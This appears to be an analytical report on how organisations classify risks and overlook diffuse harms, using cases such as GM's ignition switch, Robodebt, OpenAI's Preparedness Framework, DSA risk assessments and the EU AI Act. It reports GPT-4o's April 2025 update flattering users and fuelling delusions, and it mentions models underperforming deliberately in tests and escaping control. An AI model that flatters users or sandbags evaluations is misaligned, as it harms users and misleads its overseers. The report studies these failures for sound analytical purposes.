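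Trout also cites two historical examples. After American states in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers of nuclear plants estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved far closer to the actual rate than the government's estimate of one per 20,000 years. Other changes in industry may have contributed to the fall in injuries. Both examples involve accidents that are hard to miss, unlike many AI harms.

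Both sides want laws that make companies disclose AI risks and incidents, because insurers need that information to set prices. Trout also accepts that the market will probably not cover AI catastrophes on its own. Insurers alerted to the danger would exclude it from their policies, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which are not independent enough to challenge them. He proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that governments require catastrophe cover if the developers do not.

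### What insurers ask about AI

The questions a company must answer to get cover would be the clearest test of whether insurance broadens its attention, but insurers' AI questionnaires are largely not public, so the evidence is indirect. Leung and colleagues report that insurers who cover employers against claims by staff and job applicants want documented controls on bias. In this case insurers are asking about harm to people, and rejected applicants can sue over that harm.

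AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which refers to the security catalogues behind the 55 threats. Some of the checks by Armilla and by Munich Re's small-business insurer also refer to them. A company preparing for such an audit will probably learn a great deal about prompt injection but little about customers who come to rely too heavily on its chatbot. Munich Re's performance guarantees instead depend on regular reports of how well a model is performing. These reports could reveal a slow decline that no customer had complained about, if the company had promised its customers the quality that was declining.

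Insurers' questions can also lead companies to produce paperwork without learning more about their AI's risks. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may require "symbolic safeguards" that make a company easier to defend in court without making its AI safer. Documented bias controls could be an example if an insurer checks that the document exists but never tests the model.

Big “I” reports that Insuraviews analysts expect insurers to start adding exceptions to the exclusions for AI use that a company has disclosed and can audit. To qualify, a company would have to list its AI systems, which some of the financial firms that ASIC reviewed could not readily do.

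## Four harms that had or lacked a category

Regulators' reviews and insurers' forms record what a company reports at one moment. After a failure, investigators can trace a single danger over years, from the person who first noticed it to the committee that finally acted. Four cases are documented well enough to compare who saw the harm first, which category staff put it in, how that category affected the response, and what led staff to change it. The cases concern a faulty car part, an automated welfare scheme, a chatbot that flattered its users and an AI model that can break into computer networks.

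### A stalling car as a matter of convenience

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not open in a crash. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), which includes a statement of facts that GM accepted as true.

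The engineer in charge of the switch knew of the fault before anyone bought the car. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell below GM's specification, but he approved it anyway, writing that he was tired of "the switch from hell". Customers, journalists and GM's test drivers soon reported stalls. A quality manager experienced a stall himself and considered it a matter of convenience, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the car off.

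GM's staff had noticed the fault but classed it as a matter of customer convenience, as GM Authority (2014) reports from the investigation that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas. Staff reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to a passage of Valukas's report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), agreed at the time that stalls were not necessarily safety issues.

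The label meant that a repair had to pay for itself. GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries in November 2004 and closed it four months later because no remedy was "an acceptable business case". It also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The first two groups of cars that GM recalled in 2014 totalled 1,367,146, so changing their keys from the start would have cost less than $1.4 million. GM later forfeited $900 million. The Cobalt's performance manager had argued at the time that losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

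The label also kept the fault out of the recall process. Suspected safety defects went first to a weekly meeting of three managers and lawyers. In the summer of 2005 they decided that the switch was not a safety concern, so it went no further. Valukas concluded that this classification led staff to treat the problem with less urgency and effort, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Instead of recalling the cars, GM sent dealers a bulletin offering customers a small insert for the key. About 430 customers received one in nine years.

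### Words that GM told staff to avoid

Staff chose the bulletin's wording to keep the regulator away. Some at GM regarded "stall" as a "hot" word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The U.S. Department of Justice says the manager who controlled the wording deliberately left the word out, although he knew customers would use it. As a result, a dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not have found the one that described the fault.

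In January 2008, GM held a training session for engineers with slides that listed dozens of "judgment words" to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but others were ordinary engineering terms. The slides suggested replacements for a few of the words. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), in which GM admitted that it had reported the defect too late, reproduces the slides.

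| Instead of | Engineers should write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10mm |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

Some of this is good advice. "Broke and separated 10mm" is more informative than "failed", and the slides also told engineers to make sure that the risks they identified were dealt with. But American law required GM to report any "defect" related to "motor vehicle safety", and the list replaced both "defect" and "safety". An engineer who followed it could accurately describe a dangerous fault without using the words that would have prompted a lawyer to ask whether GM had to report it.

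The slides also criticised comments from employees who drove company cars. They gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of a comment that did not help to solve problems, and a description of windscreen wipers that kept stopping as an example of one that did. The order required GM to disavow such statements in its training. Staff had made the original decision three years before the slides, so the slides cannot explain it, but they could have made it harder to reopen.

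### Whether the label or ignorance was to blame

Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the US Senate that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail once the key had turned. On this account, they labelled the switch as they did because they did not know about the airbag failure, and someone who knew would have called the switch a safety defect under the same categories.

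But the label made it less likely that anyone at GM would find out. In February 2007 a police officer who examined a fatal Cobalt crash suggested that the switch had kept the airbags from opening. Two months later a report by Indiana University made the same connection and cited GM's bulletin. These outsiders treated the crash as a safety question, and needed only the wrecked car and a published document to make the connection. GM's engineers did not reach that conclusion until 2012, although some employees had understood since 2001 that the airbags would not work without power.

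GM's other decisions are also hard to explain by ignorance alone. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The switch caused cars to lose power steering and other functions, but GM did not recall any for it until four years later.

Lawsuits eventually led to progress on the problem. By early 2011, GM lawyers handling airbag claims had noticed that the ignition was often off in these crashes. Outside lawyers warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages, and GM's legal staff took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the safety investigators. In 2013, an investigator for a dead woman's family took two switches apart and compared them. GM had not done this in more than seven years of inquiries, the subcommittee's chairman said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition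 Switch Recall* (2016). The comparison showed that the engineer had quietly improved the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, which had misled investigators for years.

Legal risk therefore did more for drivers here than the safety process did. But even the right category did not lead to quick action. Some staff knew from the spring of 2012 that the switch was a safety defect. Staff still kept the matter outside the normal recall process for about 20 months while they prepared answers for regulators, journalists and customers, and one more person died in that time. GM had to tell the regulator within five working days of deciding that a defect was related to safety, and an immediate legal duty like this gives people a reason to put off using the label.

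### Robodebt as a saving

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme often took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 from July, when the Australian tax year starts, to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits until the end of June. The calculation would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government would treat the benefits as overpaid unless the person could produce old payslips. From 2016 software did most of this with little human checking.

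Officials raised concerns before the scheme began. In 2014 an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023). Her director agreed but felt pressed for time. That December, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, *Report*, 2023).

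The proposal reached ministers in early 2015 as a way to save money in the budget. The document Cabinet used to make its decision showed the saving but no longer included the warning that the law would have to change, although one department had the legal doubt on file.

The savings category also made harm to recipients appear as a gain in the accounts, because it included each wrong debt that somebody paid. In the billing example, harm to customers cost the company little because few complained. Here the share returned to the organisation was negative, and the scheme looked more successful as its errors spread. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

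Later warnings often stayed unfinished. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version. PwC, a consulting firm the government had paid to review the scheme, did not deliver a final report either. The American lawyers who asked for computer security assessments to stay in draft did something similar, but the Australian officials were protecting a government policy and a budget saving. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined the conduct of six people referred by the royal commission, with separate chapters on the legal advice, the PwC report and an earlier investigation by the Ombudsman.

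People who received the debts, and those who helped them, moved the problem to another category. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging, but the government did not appeal, so each ruling applied only to the person who had brought the case. Legal aid lawyers then took test cases to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid and stopped relying on the method. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

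According to a summary by APRA (2024), the commission recommended, among other things, adding items to the form for new policy proposals. Each proposal would state whether it needs a change in the law, include the legal advice behind that answer and carry standard statements about legal risk. Officials already had words for the legal doubt they left out, so a new heading would not have told them anything. But to keep the doubt out, somebody would have had to write a false answer, which is easier to detect than an omission and riskier for the person who signs.

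Robodebt also shows that organisations without shareholders can overlook diffuse harm. A budget target had much the same effect as a profit target. But people can sue a government for breaking its own laws, and public hearings later exposed papers that a company could have kept confidential.

### How OpenAI chose which dangers to track

AI developers now publish lists of the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first list, published in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each from "low" to "critical", and promised a separate process for spotting dangers that nobody had thought of.

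The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Its research categories cover dangers that OpenAI studies but considers less established, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. Persuasion is in neither group. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

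OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and models, which prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because other developers' lists already omitted persuasion. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter.

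To join the list, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The table shows a rough application of these five tests to two dangers.

| Test | A model that helps to carry out cyberattacks | A chatbot whose flattery feeds delusions or dependence |
|---|---|---|
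| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, testers can see whether it broke in | Poorly in April 2025 |
| Severe | Yes, if it could disable hospitals or power grids | Only if the harm to many people is added up |
| New | Yes, if it allows attacks that people could not manage before | Arguable, because flattery is old but its scale is new |
| Immediate or irreversible | Yes | Mostly gradual, although a suicide is irreversible |

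Diffuse harms have an especially hard time passing the severity test. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A $50 harm to each of them would total $25 billion, which is more than most industrial disasters cost but far below OpenAI's threshold.

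A catastrophic-risk framework has to leave some harms out, because a company that tracked every harm under the same rules would probably test none of them well. OpenAI also tests for harms outside its framework, so it isn't necessarily ignoring the ones it leaves out. Leaving out a harm matters if nobody else in the company can stop a release because of it.

### The update that flattered its users

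On 25 April 2025, ten days after the revised list appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Its account describes each stage of testing, and the software developer Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a technical outage.

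OpenAI had checked the update with automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and with safety tests that could block a release. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although some included questions about suicide or health. Experts also tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in a trial that compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The automated results looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version.

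Some of the experts were the first to notice that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they described it as a change in tone and style, and nobody flagged flattery explicitly. OpenAI had discussed the danger of flattery before but had no release test for it. Its research on users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT was under way but was not part of the release process. Managers therefore had to weigh the experts' impressions against several favourable numbers, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

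This comes close to the effect that critics of categories describe. People in the company sensed a problem but had no heading or score for it, and no rule allowing it to stop a release. They described it as a problem of tone, which sounds like a matter of taste. People in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to causes missing from a list, and OpenAI's managers similarly gave too little weight to a concern that did not appear in their results.

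Commercial incentives are a rival explanation. OpenAI said the update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' approval therefore helped cause the problem, and OpenAI then treated approval in the trial as evidence that the update was good. A company that relies on customers' reactions will struggle to notice a harm that customers enjoy, whatever risk categories it uses.

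Removing the persuasion category probably made little difference. It covered models that change people's beliefs, while a flattering model mostly confirms what they already think. In 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, its highest rating in any of the four categories, and the rules at the time allowed the company to release a model with that score. Even a tracked category might not have applied to the April update, because the framework was written mainly for new and more capable models and this update was routine. According to Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that a company has trained further for a particular purpose.

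Users drew attention to the problem by posting examples online within days. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a release even when it could not measure them well. A newspaper investigation into users who had developed delusions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compared OpenAI's statements with its actions.

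In October 2025, after the first lawsuits over users' suicides, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It also estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment, and the company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. But six months earlier, no published figure existed. Emotional reliance had seemed too vague for a release test, but OpenAI was able to measure it at least partly once it had a reason to.

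### Cyberattacks, a danger with thresholds

OpenAI listed cyberattacks as a tracked danger in 2023, when its models were still poor at hacking, so the category did not depend on anyone noticing a victim first. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical.

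The category therefore sets in advance who tests a model, which results count as alarming and what must follow. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network. It said this supported the rating. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and an error in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on the same network. Because the tests existed before models had this ability, the institute could notice the danger as it emerged.

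People can still disagree about where to set a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the revised version came out, praises the framework's structure but raises concerns about its thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks. It also notes that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A model can therefore be in the right category and at the right level while people disagree about whether the response is enough.

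### Why the two OpenAI cases are not an experiment

The flattering update and the hacking tests are the closest of the four cases to a controlled comparison, because both come from OpenAI under the same framework, which listed hacking as a danger but not flattery. A supporter of the claim about categories would say that OpenAI found the danger it had listed and missed the other.

However, other differences between the two dangers would produce the same result. Testers can give a model a network and see whether it breaks in, and security specialists have been building such exercises for decades. Emotional dependence has no comparably clear test, because a long conversation about a bereavement may help one user and isolate another, and the transcripts could look alike.

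The people at risk differ too. Banks, hospitals and governments have security staff who follow hacking and can put pressure on a developer, while many users liked the flattery. OpenAI also gained from pleasing its users, whereas it would not gain from an attack on a hospital. The cases are more than a year apart, and OpenAI's models, its staff and the outside scrutiny of both changed in that time.

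Measurability and categories are also hard to separate. OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, so staff are less likely to develop measures for the rest, which keeps those dangers off the list. Emotional reliance shows that a company can break this cycle. So does Google DeepMind, which added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Two developers of similar models made opposite decisions about related dangers, so difficulty of measurement alone cannot determine what goes on a list.

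A better comparison would look at how OpenAI handled emotional reliance in releases before and after adding it to its standard tests. If staff delayed or changed later models because of those tests, the category itself would have had an effect. But the lawsuits and press coverage from the same months could still explain the extra care.

### What an inquiry does not see

Three of the four cases are known because something went wrong and investigators traced the cause. Suppose GM's staff classed 1,000 faults as matters of convenience and were right about 995 of them. An inquiry would examine the other five and find that the label had hidden a danger every time. Nobody has published how many faults GM actually classed correctly. GM had to separate safety defects from other faults, since treating every minor fault as a safety defect would have left its investigators less time for the ignition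 switch.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Valukas and his colleagues already knew which part had failed when they interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. With that much material, they could easily find a warning, and they could recognise it more easily than people could in 2005. Hindsight can also make the testers' sense that GPT-4o was slightly off look more significant. OpenAI had released several major updates to the model before, and has not said how often testers felt the same about versions that caused no trouble. If they often did, the managers' decision to trust the numbers looks more reasonable.

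The most useful evidence is what people wrote or decided before they knew the outcome. GM's performance manager objected while the first inquiry was open, and a newspaper columnist mocked GM in June 2005 for pretending that an engine switching itself off was not a safety issue. Australian government lawyers gave their advice before the first debt notice went out. These people judged without hindsight, but they may have been a few accurate critics among many mistaken ones.

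Investigators also have their own interests. GM paid for Valukas's report, and members of Congress complained that it blamed many individuals but no senior leader and did not fully explain why GM had not considered stalling a safety issue. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of its own release tests, and it had more reason to admit a gap in its testing, which it could fix, than a decision to put growth first.

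The cases also leave out the harms that would matter most to the argument. The stalling cars left wreckage, the debt notices had an official letterhead, and users could post ChatGPT's flattery online. An overcharge like the one in the billing example leaves no such evidence, so no file would show whether staff noticed it or how they categorised it.

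## Outside rules that set the categories

In the stalling car, Robodebt and flattery cases, outsiders pushed the organisation to change how it classified the harm. Lawmakers and regulators can act earlier by listing the harms a company must consider. Several have done so, and the results give some idea of whether companies look harder for harms when someone else chooses the categories.

### Longer reports after a disclosure rule

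Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review studies which found that US companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance on it. Researchers still disagree about whether the longer passages were more informative. Studies of climate risk found that companies often under-reported it until regulators intervened.

In 2023 the SEC went further and required companies' annual reports to include an item, separate from the list of risk factors, describing how they govern and manage cyber risk. Companies must now explain what they do about a danger as well as name it, which should make it harder to copy a competitor's wording.

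Before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of the growth in disclosure a rule caused. The share of British annual reports that mention AI risk tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to Jaworski and Sutton, although no rule specifically required companies to discuss AI. Companies might also have written more about hacking without guidance, because attacks were in the news.

### A list written by the European Union

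The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a stronger test because it names harms to the public and makes companies look for them. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year. The phrase here means harm that a very large service may do to society, which is closer to diffuse harm than to many firms failing together. Most of these services use AI to choose what people see.

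Article 34 groups the risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the list is not exhaustive. A platform must therefore consider other dangers of the same kind, including those that come from the design of its own recommendation system.

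Between 22 November and 4 December 2024, 19 of the 25 services covered by the rule published their assessments for the first time, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. Some assessments discussed harms that would rarely matter to an investor. Google considered the risk that YouTube "stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and listed countermeasures such as bedtime reminders. X wrote that heavy use of social media might increase the risk of depression and social isolation.

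These examples come from the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025), which covers Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The group thinks the companies probably relied heavily on existing material instead of analysing their services afresh. If so, the law affected what they published more than what they knew about their services.

### What reviewers found missing

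Companies did not always examine the harms that legal categories covered. Every social media platform has features that may encourage compulsive use, but among the reports the group read, only YouTube's dealt explicitly with addictive design. Facebook's 95-page report mentioned "problematic use" once, in passing. X responded to the risk of heavy use by citing its ban on posts that encourage suicide, which does not address how long people stay on the site.

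The reports also focused on what users post and included little about how the platforms themselves work. TikTok, for example, discussed mental health mainly in connection with suicide challenges and hoaxes. A platform can blame users for harmful posts, but it is responsible for its own recommendation system. In their filings, American technology companies similarly tend to attribute AI's dangers to customers and suppliers.

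Companies gave little evidence that the measures they listed worked. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, notes that YouTube did not show whether its time-management tools reduce the risk of addiction. Listing a measure also did not commit a company to keeping it. X cited its block button as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed the feature in 2024 so that blocked accounts could still read a user's public posts.

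Later rounds of assessments showed limited improvement. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed the risk assessments that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X published from 2023 to 2025. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), it reports some progress but finds that many claims still lack supporting data, even though the assessments often exceed 100 pages. Platforms also paid less attention to fundamental rights than to other risks, and in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), ECNL asks them to close this gap. Two other civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, reviewed seven services and were more critical. Arning, who works for Liberties, writes that the assessments published in November 2025 showed no relevant progress over the previous set.

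EU officials were more favourable than the critics. In their first overview of the risks, which drew on the platforms' own data, they judged that the platforms managed them effectively on the whole, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The critics campaign for stricter rules, and they read published summaries, which may leave out some of a platform's work on a risk. But an overview based on the platforms' data cannot reveal a harm that the platforms never measured.

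*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found no official guidance on how to carry out systemic risk assessments, and every platform in its sample used its own approach except Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) adds that methods for assessing these risks, which include harm to fundamental rights, are still missing. The EU had set the risk categories but no scale for rating impact, and each company chose its own.

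### A heading that supervisors deleted

American bank supervisors have instead removed a category. In 1995 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, began organising its examinations around nine kinds of risk, including reputation risk. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would no longer examine banks for reputation risk (OCC (2025)). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced similar plans the same month, and the Federal Reserve followed in June (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026)).

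The OCC and FDIC then made the change a rule, effective 9 June 2026 (Federal Register (2026)). It forbids them to criticise or penalise a bank for reputation risk, which covers damage to public perception with no clear and direct link to the bank's financial or operational condition. The agencies argued that examiners could not predict public opinion, and that the category let examiners press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*.

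The OCC also found that its old reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for examiners' standard ratings of such things as capital, earnings and liquidity. Formal warnings that mentioned reputation did not predict failure either.

This is the closest available study of the category's value, but its question is narrow. The OCC measured harm to the bank, so a rating that drew attention to customer harm would have looked worthless unless the bank collapsed. A rating that prompted a bank to avert its own collapse would also have had no failure to predict. The analysis does not cover what banks no longer noticed after examiners stopped asking about it.

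One opponent of the rule argued that reputation risk had let examiners intervene early, while a pattern of discriminatory or predatory practices was still developing. The agencies replied that such practices remain illegal and that examiners will still enforce those laws. That reply covers harms already recognised as illegal, but ASIC's review found that firms often did not see how AI could lead them to breach an existing duty.

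The rule leaves banks free to track reputation themselves, and they have a commercial reason to do so. "Banking is a reputation-based business," Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, said in American Banker's *Reputational risk rule shows why subjectivity is so hard to ban*. The trade publication Risk.net ran an article headlined *Why US banks are not taking their eye off reputational risk*. If banks keep watching a risk that supervisors have dropped, the likely loss of customers matters more to them than the official list. Another OCC and FDIC rule raises the bar for formal criticism by supervisors and makes banks more responsible for managing downside risk themselves, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*.

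### Risk to people in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends risk management beyond a company's own losses to harm suffered by other people. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. A hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower is therefore a risk under Article 9 even if no applicant sues.

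ISO's general definition, by contrast, ties risk to an organisation's objectives. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the Act with existing international standards and concluded that ISO's guidance on AI risk was a poor fit because of this definition. European standards bodies are therefore drafting their own standards. A company that follows ISO's guidance may have a complete risk register and still lack the analysis that Article 9 requires.

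Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. A lender's supplier could correct a model that wrongly refuses some applicants, but changing the design would not reveal what happens when most lenders in a country rely on the same model. The billing tool and the retailer's chatbot would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

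The Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Its bans on a few uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have backed a delay until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Evidence of how Article 9 changes companies' risk registers will take years to appear.

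### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate category of systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk specific to their advanced capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. It names four such risks:

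- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Developers that sign the code must also search for other systemic risks. The suggested areas include public mental health, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. Many of these appeared in none of the 50 filings in the American sample.

The code appeared three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of tracked dangers. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation after all. Google also signed, two months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The timing suggests that an outside list can change a developer's own, although Google may already have planned the addition.

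The duty to search for other risks is harder to judge. The developer decides which possible risks to investigate and whether they are serious enough to count as systemic. As in the fault-tree experiments, a developer's staff could give too little weight to the code's open heading, particularly if only the four named risks have established tests.

### American state laws and the size of a disaster

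California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

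New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, then agreed to bring the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a developer keeps its promises, but it will not reveal much about smaller harms if those promises concern only catastrophes.

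If 1,000 firms used the same faulty billing model, customers would lose roughly a billion dollars in total, but California's definition would exclude this diffuse harm for three reasons. The loss would consist of hundreds of millions of small events, an arithmetic error is not one of the listed causes, and the billing model is probably not a frontier model. Users' growing dependence on a chatbot would not count either, however many of them it affected. The table applies four of the outside definitions to three of the example harms.

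| Rule | Billing tool overcharges 400,000 customers by £2 | Adults come to rely on a chatbot for every decision | Most lenders use the same flawed credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Only on a very large platform, as a consumer protection issue | Yes, if the chatbot is part of a very large platform | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | No, billing is not a high-risk use | Usually not | Yes for each wrongly refused applicant, but not for the fall in lending |
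| EU code of practice | Very unlikely | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health | Only if the flaw lies in a general-purpose model |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |

California's lawmakers had reasons to write a narrow definition. Developers can build tests for a short list of extreme dangers, and a law covering every harm might slow releases without making any disaster less likely. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, still apply to smaller harms. But a developer that took its risk categories only from SB 53 would have no heading for any of the three examples.

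### Scoring harm to people

One remedy is to add a second impact scale to the risk register to measure effects on people outside the company. The billing error would score 1 for the £16,000 it costs the company and perhaps 3 for the £800,000 it costs customers, and staff would report the two scores to the board separately. In Robodebt, a separate column for recipients' losses would have shown the harm alongside the budget saving.

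Meta's scale for rating risks takes into account how many people were exposed to them, according to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, but Meta did not publish the numbers behind its ratings. So a company can adopt a scale for harm to people without letting outsiders check how it applies that scale.

Some harms are also hard to put on a scale, because there is no standard unit for lost privacy or a weaker press. A high score would not make the company act either, unless its directors set a limit on the harm it may do to customers. But the scale does make the choice visible, since a director who refused to pay for a repair would have seen the £800,000 beside the repair's price.

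### Reporting harm that costs the company nothing

One reason US filings leave out so many harms to society is that what belongs in a filing depends on investors' interests. Double materiality would remove that reason by requiring companies to report their effects on other people as well as risks to themselves.

The DSA assessments are the nearest test of the idea for algorithms, because platforms must consider harm to the public whether or not it costs them anything. They suggest that companies would mention more subjects, but often in vague terms. Google's assessment of its search engine, for example, mentions media pluralism, but as something its investment in information quality supports.

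Companies object to the cost of reporting under the EU's sustainability rules, which use double materiality. EU lawmakers have shared the concern, and in late 2025 they agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Companies also decide for themselves which effects are material, so a retailer would have to recognise that the billing error belongs under the topic of consumers before reporting it.

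### Pooling incident reports

A regulator would need to pool reports from many companies to see the full scale of a failure they share, because no company could see it from its own register. If 1,000 firms each reported £16,000 in refunds for the same billing error, the regulator could see £16 million in losses and a common supplier. It could then ask how many customers had paid too much and find the other £784 million in unrefunded overcharges.

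Whether this worked would depend on the reporting threshold. If firms had to report only losses above £100,000, the regulator would receive no reports. If the threshold were based on the number of people affected, the first firm to notice the error would have to report it. The incident reports that California requires from frontier developers concern loss of control, catastrophic harm and similar events, so they will contain little about overcharges. The AI Act's incident rules for high-risk systems are broader, since they include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

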